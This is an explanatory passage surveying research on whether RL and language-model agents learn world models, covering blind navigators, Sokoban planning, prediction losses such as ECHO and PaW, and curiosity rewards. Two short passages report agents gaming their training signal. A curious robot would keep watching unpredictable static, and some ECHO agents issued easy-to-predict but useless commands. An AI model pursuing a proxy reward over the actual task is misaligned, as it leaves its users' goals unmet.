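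The models' errors mostly didn't stop the agents from doing their tasks. In one model, the pole came to rest at a slant, but a policy needs only an occasional real observation to keep a pole balanced. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical model made reliable predictions only for moves down and to the right, which was enough for the task. In a car-racing game, the models tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view, but agents could still drive with 30% of the real frames.

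In the pole task, the reward-trained models could produce better policies than a model of the same size trained to predict the next observation. This advantage disappeared when the prediction-trained model was ten times as wide. Training on reward may have focused a small network's limited capacity on the part of the dynamics that mattered for the task.

But the design itself did a good deal to encourage prediction, because the second network's output had to stand in for an observation. Even so, in the grid world, when that network had a more general architecture, it learned transitions that the researchers could not interpret, and the agents trained with it did only somewhat worse.

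### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach given coordinates in 3D scans of real houses. The agents had no camera or touch sensor and received only their own position and heading and the goal's location. Their recurrent network had no map-like structure, and they had no separate network for a world model. Training rewarded them only for getting closer to the goal and reaching it.

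In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time. Their path efficiency, which compares each successful path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, was 63%. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46%, even with perfect advice on whether to turn left or right. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

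To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it at the end of a trip into a second agent, which they sent from the same start to the same goal. This agent cut out detours and rarely followed walls, and its path efficiency was 85%, compared with 63% for the original. A second agent with an empty memory also did better than the original, so the transplanted memory accounts for only about 13 percentage points of the gain. It helped equally on the way back from the goal to the start, so it was not just a list of moves to repeat.

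The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory. The overlap between the predicted and real free space averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained agent that had followed the same path. Some correct predictions were of places the agent had not visited. The drawing network could partly guess these from how houses usually look, for example by adding a second wall parallel to the first to make a corridor.

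The memory held less accurate information about where the agent had been during a detour than during the rest of the trip. Agents trained in a single building with fixed coordinates memorised its shortest paths, and their success rate was 100% there and 0% in new buildings. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a map in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that the camera allowed easier solutions, which would fit Brooks's view that a robot can often sense what it needs instead of storing it.

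### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

The blind agents' maps are evidence of a learned state, but planning also requires predictions about future actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such predictions in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

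The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps. Its network has three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move, and each layer holds 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did much better than probes that received only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

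The routes grew over time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the agent's network first represented a direct but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the readings predicted its later actions better.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the network's activity, to discourage the short route and start the agent on the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, compared with the effect of adding random directions:

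| Edited layer | Agent walks the long way | With random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is strong evidence that the plans influence behaviour. The plans also appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra steps to think.

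The probes decoded predictions of what would happen under the agent's own policy, which is also what a successor representation encodes, so they do not show that the network can predict the result of an arbitrary sequence of moves. But the network discarded impossible routes in a way that suggests it had learned at least some of the rules for moving boxes. The architecture probably helped, since it has a place for each square and repeats the same computation several times. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but did not establish whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

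### Adding prediction to reward

Designers do not have to choose one objective. They can add a prediction task to a model-free agent and train the same network on both:

L = L_reward + λ · L_prediction

The prediction task is auxiliary, meaning the agent doesn't use its predictions when it acts. An auxiliary task can affect behaviour only by changing weights the policy also uses, whereas Dreamer trains its policy on predicted experience. Shrivastava and colleagues note that earlier model-free agents, including game-playing ones, learned to predict pixels, rewards, future observations or latent states as an auxiliary task, to improve their internal representations when reward was sparse.

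For language-model agents, the method is cheap because the network already processes the environment's replies as context for its next action. In an early version, Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025), in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, trained models to predict the state that their function calls would lead to, which raised their success rates on a function-calling benchmark. *ECHO* instead adds the prediction of terminal output to GRPO, with λ at 0.05. The researchers trained three models on 8,770 tasks and measured the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

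| Starting model | New tasks of the same kind: reward only | Reward and prediction | TerminalBench-2.0: reward only | Reward and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, first trained on expert demonstrations | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.2 | 10.8 |

The TerminalBench scores come from five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 445 attempts in total, so the doubling for Qwen3-8B means 23 successes instead of 12. For the model that had learned from experts, the difference is one success. The results on tasks similar to the training set are more convincing.

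Shrivastava and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted the terminal's replies to commands issued by a stronger model. Reward training alone had hardly changed this ability, though it had raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on new tasks from 34% to 55%, so an agent can get much better at a task without getting much better at predicting its environment. With the added prediction loss, Qwen3-14B's error fell from 0.24 to 0.07 nats per token on tasks like those in training, and from 0.39 to 0.31 on a less similar set.

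But any additional training signal might help when reward is scarce, whether or not it teaches the agent about its environment. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, tested this with a similar method called PaW. Their agents did household tasks in a text environment (ALFWorld) and bought products in a simulated shop (WebShop). For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the success rates were:

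| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Reward and the real next observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Reward and observations that followed other actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Reward and random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| Reward and the real next observations, with the standard prediction loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers paired actions with the wrong observations, so the gain seems to come from learning what actions do. The benefit was largest where reward training had failed. A small Llama model succeeded in the shop 4% of the time with reward alone and 62% with PaW, while a Qwen model with 14 billion weights improved only from 75% to 77%.

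### Unpredictable text and overfitting

Training agents to predict the real observations with the standard loss made them perform worse than training on reward alone. Lu and colleagues attribute this to details that no agent could predict, such as random product codes. The standard loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual token, and it changes the network in proportion to 1 − p. A token from a random code with p = 0.01 therefore has an influence of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. PaW uses the loss 1 − p, whose influence is proportional to p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for the same token. PaW also ignores tokens once p exceeds 0.2, so that the network does not keep memorising the exact wording.

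*ECHO* uses the standard loss and still improved its agents, possibly because it gives prediction a small weight. PaW's weight can reach 1 when an agent earns little reward. Shrivastava and colleagues also saw performance level off or fall once the prediction weight, λ, reached 0.1. The two methods average their losses differently, so their weights are not strictly comparable.

The results in Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) were less consistent. The company applied the *ECHO* method to problems in Forth, a programming language that models handle poorly. With a weight of 0.05, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, began to do worse on test problems after about 50 steps. With a weight of 0.005, it did better than with reward alone for most of the run, until its test scores suddenly dropped after about 500 steps. By then it had trained on the 419 training problems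 almost ten times, so it may have overfitted, though Prime Intellect could not rule out a random crash.

On web searches, a smaller model showed signs of overfitting after about one pass through the training questions. Prime Intellect concludes that agents can train for many passes on replies that follow from rules, such as the output of a program, but soon start to memorise replies that consist mostly of facts. This agrees with the arithmetic experiments, in which networks learned a general rule only when doing so took fewer resources or less time than memorising the individual answers.

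Other researchers are more selective about what the agent should predict. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that the dynamics behind a good decision may be implicit or spread over many earlier steps, and builds prediction targets from what the policy needs to know. *Model What Matters* (2026) selects parts of an observation according to how the agent later responds to them. These methods avoid wasting effort on product codes, but they tie prediction more closely to reward. The agent may therefore fail to learn a fact that it never uses in training, even if a later task depends on it.

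A model can also be trained to predict before it is trained to act. Wolfe's *Agentic World Models* describes Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model trained to simulate environments such as terminals and websites. Training a model this way made it a better agent, even in some environments not included in the training. Agents that practised web search inside the simulator matched or outperformed agents trained on real searches.

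Training on prediction alone is less reliable once an agent is already in training. Shrivastava and colleagues continued to train their strongest agent with 8 billion weights on prediction alone for 100 steps. At the best point in each run, its success rate had risen by 10 percentage points on a set of Python tasks but fallen by 4 on a set of broader terminal tasks. Prime Intellect found that prediction alone clearly harmed a model with 4 billion weights.

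### Curiosity and the screen of static

A prediction loss can teach the robot only about places it visits. If it already knows one good route to the charger, reward gives it little reason to enter other rooms, and its predictor receives the same corridor again and again. A curiosity reward sends the robot to places where its predictions are poor:

cₜ = η · ‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖²

Here ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted image, oₜ₊₁ is the real one, and η sets how much curiosity counts. In an unfamiliar room, the predictor makes large errors, so the robot gets a high reward for going there. As the predictor learns the room, the reward falls and the robot moves on. Curiosity thus leads the robot to collect the varied data that a world model needs, even in rooms where it has no errand.

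This scheme fails when the robot meets noise it can't learn to predict. Suppose it sees the screen of static again, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The best prediction for each of the screen's 3,072 random numbers is 0.5, which leaves an average squared error of 1/12, so the total error stays at 256 however long the predictor trains. If an unfamiliar room produces a typical error of 0.1 on all 12,288 numbers, its total squared error is only about 123, and it shrinks with every visit. The robot would therefore get the most reward by continuing to watch the screen.

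Designers can avoid the trap in several ways:

- They can reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The static then earns nothing, because its error never falls.
- They can train several predictors and reward disagreement between them. With enough training, all of them predict the same grey for the static, but they still differ about rooms they have rarely seen.
- They can measure the error on features learned through inverse dynamics. Such features only need to reveal the robot's actions, so they can leave out the static. This protection may fail if the robot can press a button that changes the screen.

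Noise harms the auxiliary methods differently, because it distorts what the network learns without rewarding the agent for seeking it out. Too much weight on prediction can even lead an agent to seek predictable output instead. When Shrivastava and colleagues set this weight, λ, to 0.2, some agents ended up issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but didn't help with the task.

### Does reward training erase a world model?

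Today's language-model agents acquire much of their knowledge by predicting text before reward training begins, so it matters whether reward training preserves that knowledge. Some people expect an agent optimised for reward to lose any knowledge that doesn't help it earn reward. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, the best agent would press it and need no knowledge of the board. Chess endgame tables are a real example, since they give perfect play but contain only positions and results, not the rules used to compute them. Similarly, a small robot controller distilled from a large model might keep only what its job requires.

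Others reply that large pretrained models have room for knowledge they seldom use, and that developers stop training long before the agent reaches the best possible policy. Keeping general abilities may also be useful to an agent that has learned many tasks.

The button and the endgame tables show that an optimal agent can do without a world model, but they don't show that reward training would remove one. If knowing about the clock never affects the reward, an agent with this knowledge scores the same as one without it, so reward favours neither. Something else has to remove the knowledge, such as a penalty on large weights, training on other skills that use the same weights, or a transfer to a smaller network. Under GRPO, the reward signal also vanishes once the agent succeeds on every attempt at a task, because all the advantages are then zero.

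The most direct evidence comes from the 2026 experiments. In *ECHO*, 500 steps of reward training left the models' predictions of terminal output almost unchanged. The standard setup had no penalty for moving away from the original model, so such a penalty cannot explain the result. Prime Intellect found that reward training barely changed how well a small model predicted Wikipedia articles. Both findings support the view that knowledge survives reward training, but the training runs were fairly short, and the average scores could hide losses in particular subjects. The Wikipedia test also used only 200 short extracts.

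Adding the prediction loss improved the Wikipedia predictions. Prime Intellect suggests that it restored abilities that earlier training had suppressed. If so, the knowledge was still there but harder to use. But some of the improvement may be new learning, since the improvement was largest after training on web pages.

The blind navigators and the agents with missing observations started with no knowledge, so they cannot show whether training on reward destroys knowledge a system already has. Their partial maps and one-directional models do support the claim that reward alone produces only what a task requires. The Othello network trained on championship games represented the board poorly, but it is also weak evidence that reward destroys knowledge, because it learned to predict expert moves and never received a reward.

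A closer parallel is ungrokking, in which networks that had learned a general rule for addition lost it after further training on too few examples. That training used correct answers and a penalty on large weights instead of reward, but an agent trained for a very long time on a few tasks might lose general knowledge in the same way. A good test would be to train a pretrained agent far beyond the point where its reward stops rising, and regularly check its predictions about things the tasks never involve.

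### Shortcuts in next-token prediction

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dispute the assumption in the debate about erosion that predicting text gave the model good general knowledge to begin with. They argue that a model can lower its next-token loss by exploiting superficial correlations. From examples such as "5 + 3 = 8", it can learn that an equals sign follows the second number without learning to add. Most internet text also records results without the reasoning behind them. Han and colleagues fear that this training leaves models with habits that later reward training cannot easily undo.

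One study tested six models on simple tasks, such as sorting five items, in two obscure programming languages whose rules were given in the prompt. Average accuracy was 12% in one language and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1, which had received extensive reward training for reasoning, did best overall. However, o1 may also have differed from the others in ways besides its reward training. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

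Han and colleagues also compared training methods in Go on a nine-by-nine board. An agent trained only on reward won every game against one trained only to predict the moves of 100 top players. The researchers then trained the second agent on reward too, with a penalty for departing from its original play. The reward-only agent won 66% of games against it when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was stronger. The penalty therefore accounts for much of the difference, and the researchers accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same policy.

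The Go experiment concerns behaviour cloning, which is predicting experts' actions. *ECHO* and PaW train agents to predict how the environment responds to their own actions, including their mistakes. An agent that only copies good moves has little chance to learn what bad moves lead to, so the experiment is weak evidence against world models that learn from observations.

The paper proposes having models reason over a short context, which would offer fewer accidental correlations to exploit. The orbit experiments give this some support, since networks given a short context represented the force more clearly, although their predictions were less accurate. Next-token prediction allows shortcuts, but how well they work depends on the data. All the taxi networks learned by next-token prediction, and only the one trained on random walks coped well with detours.
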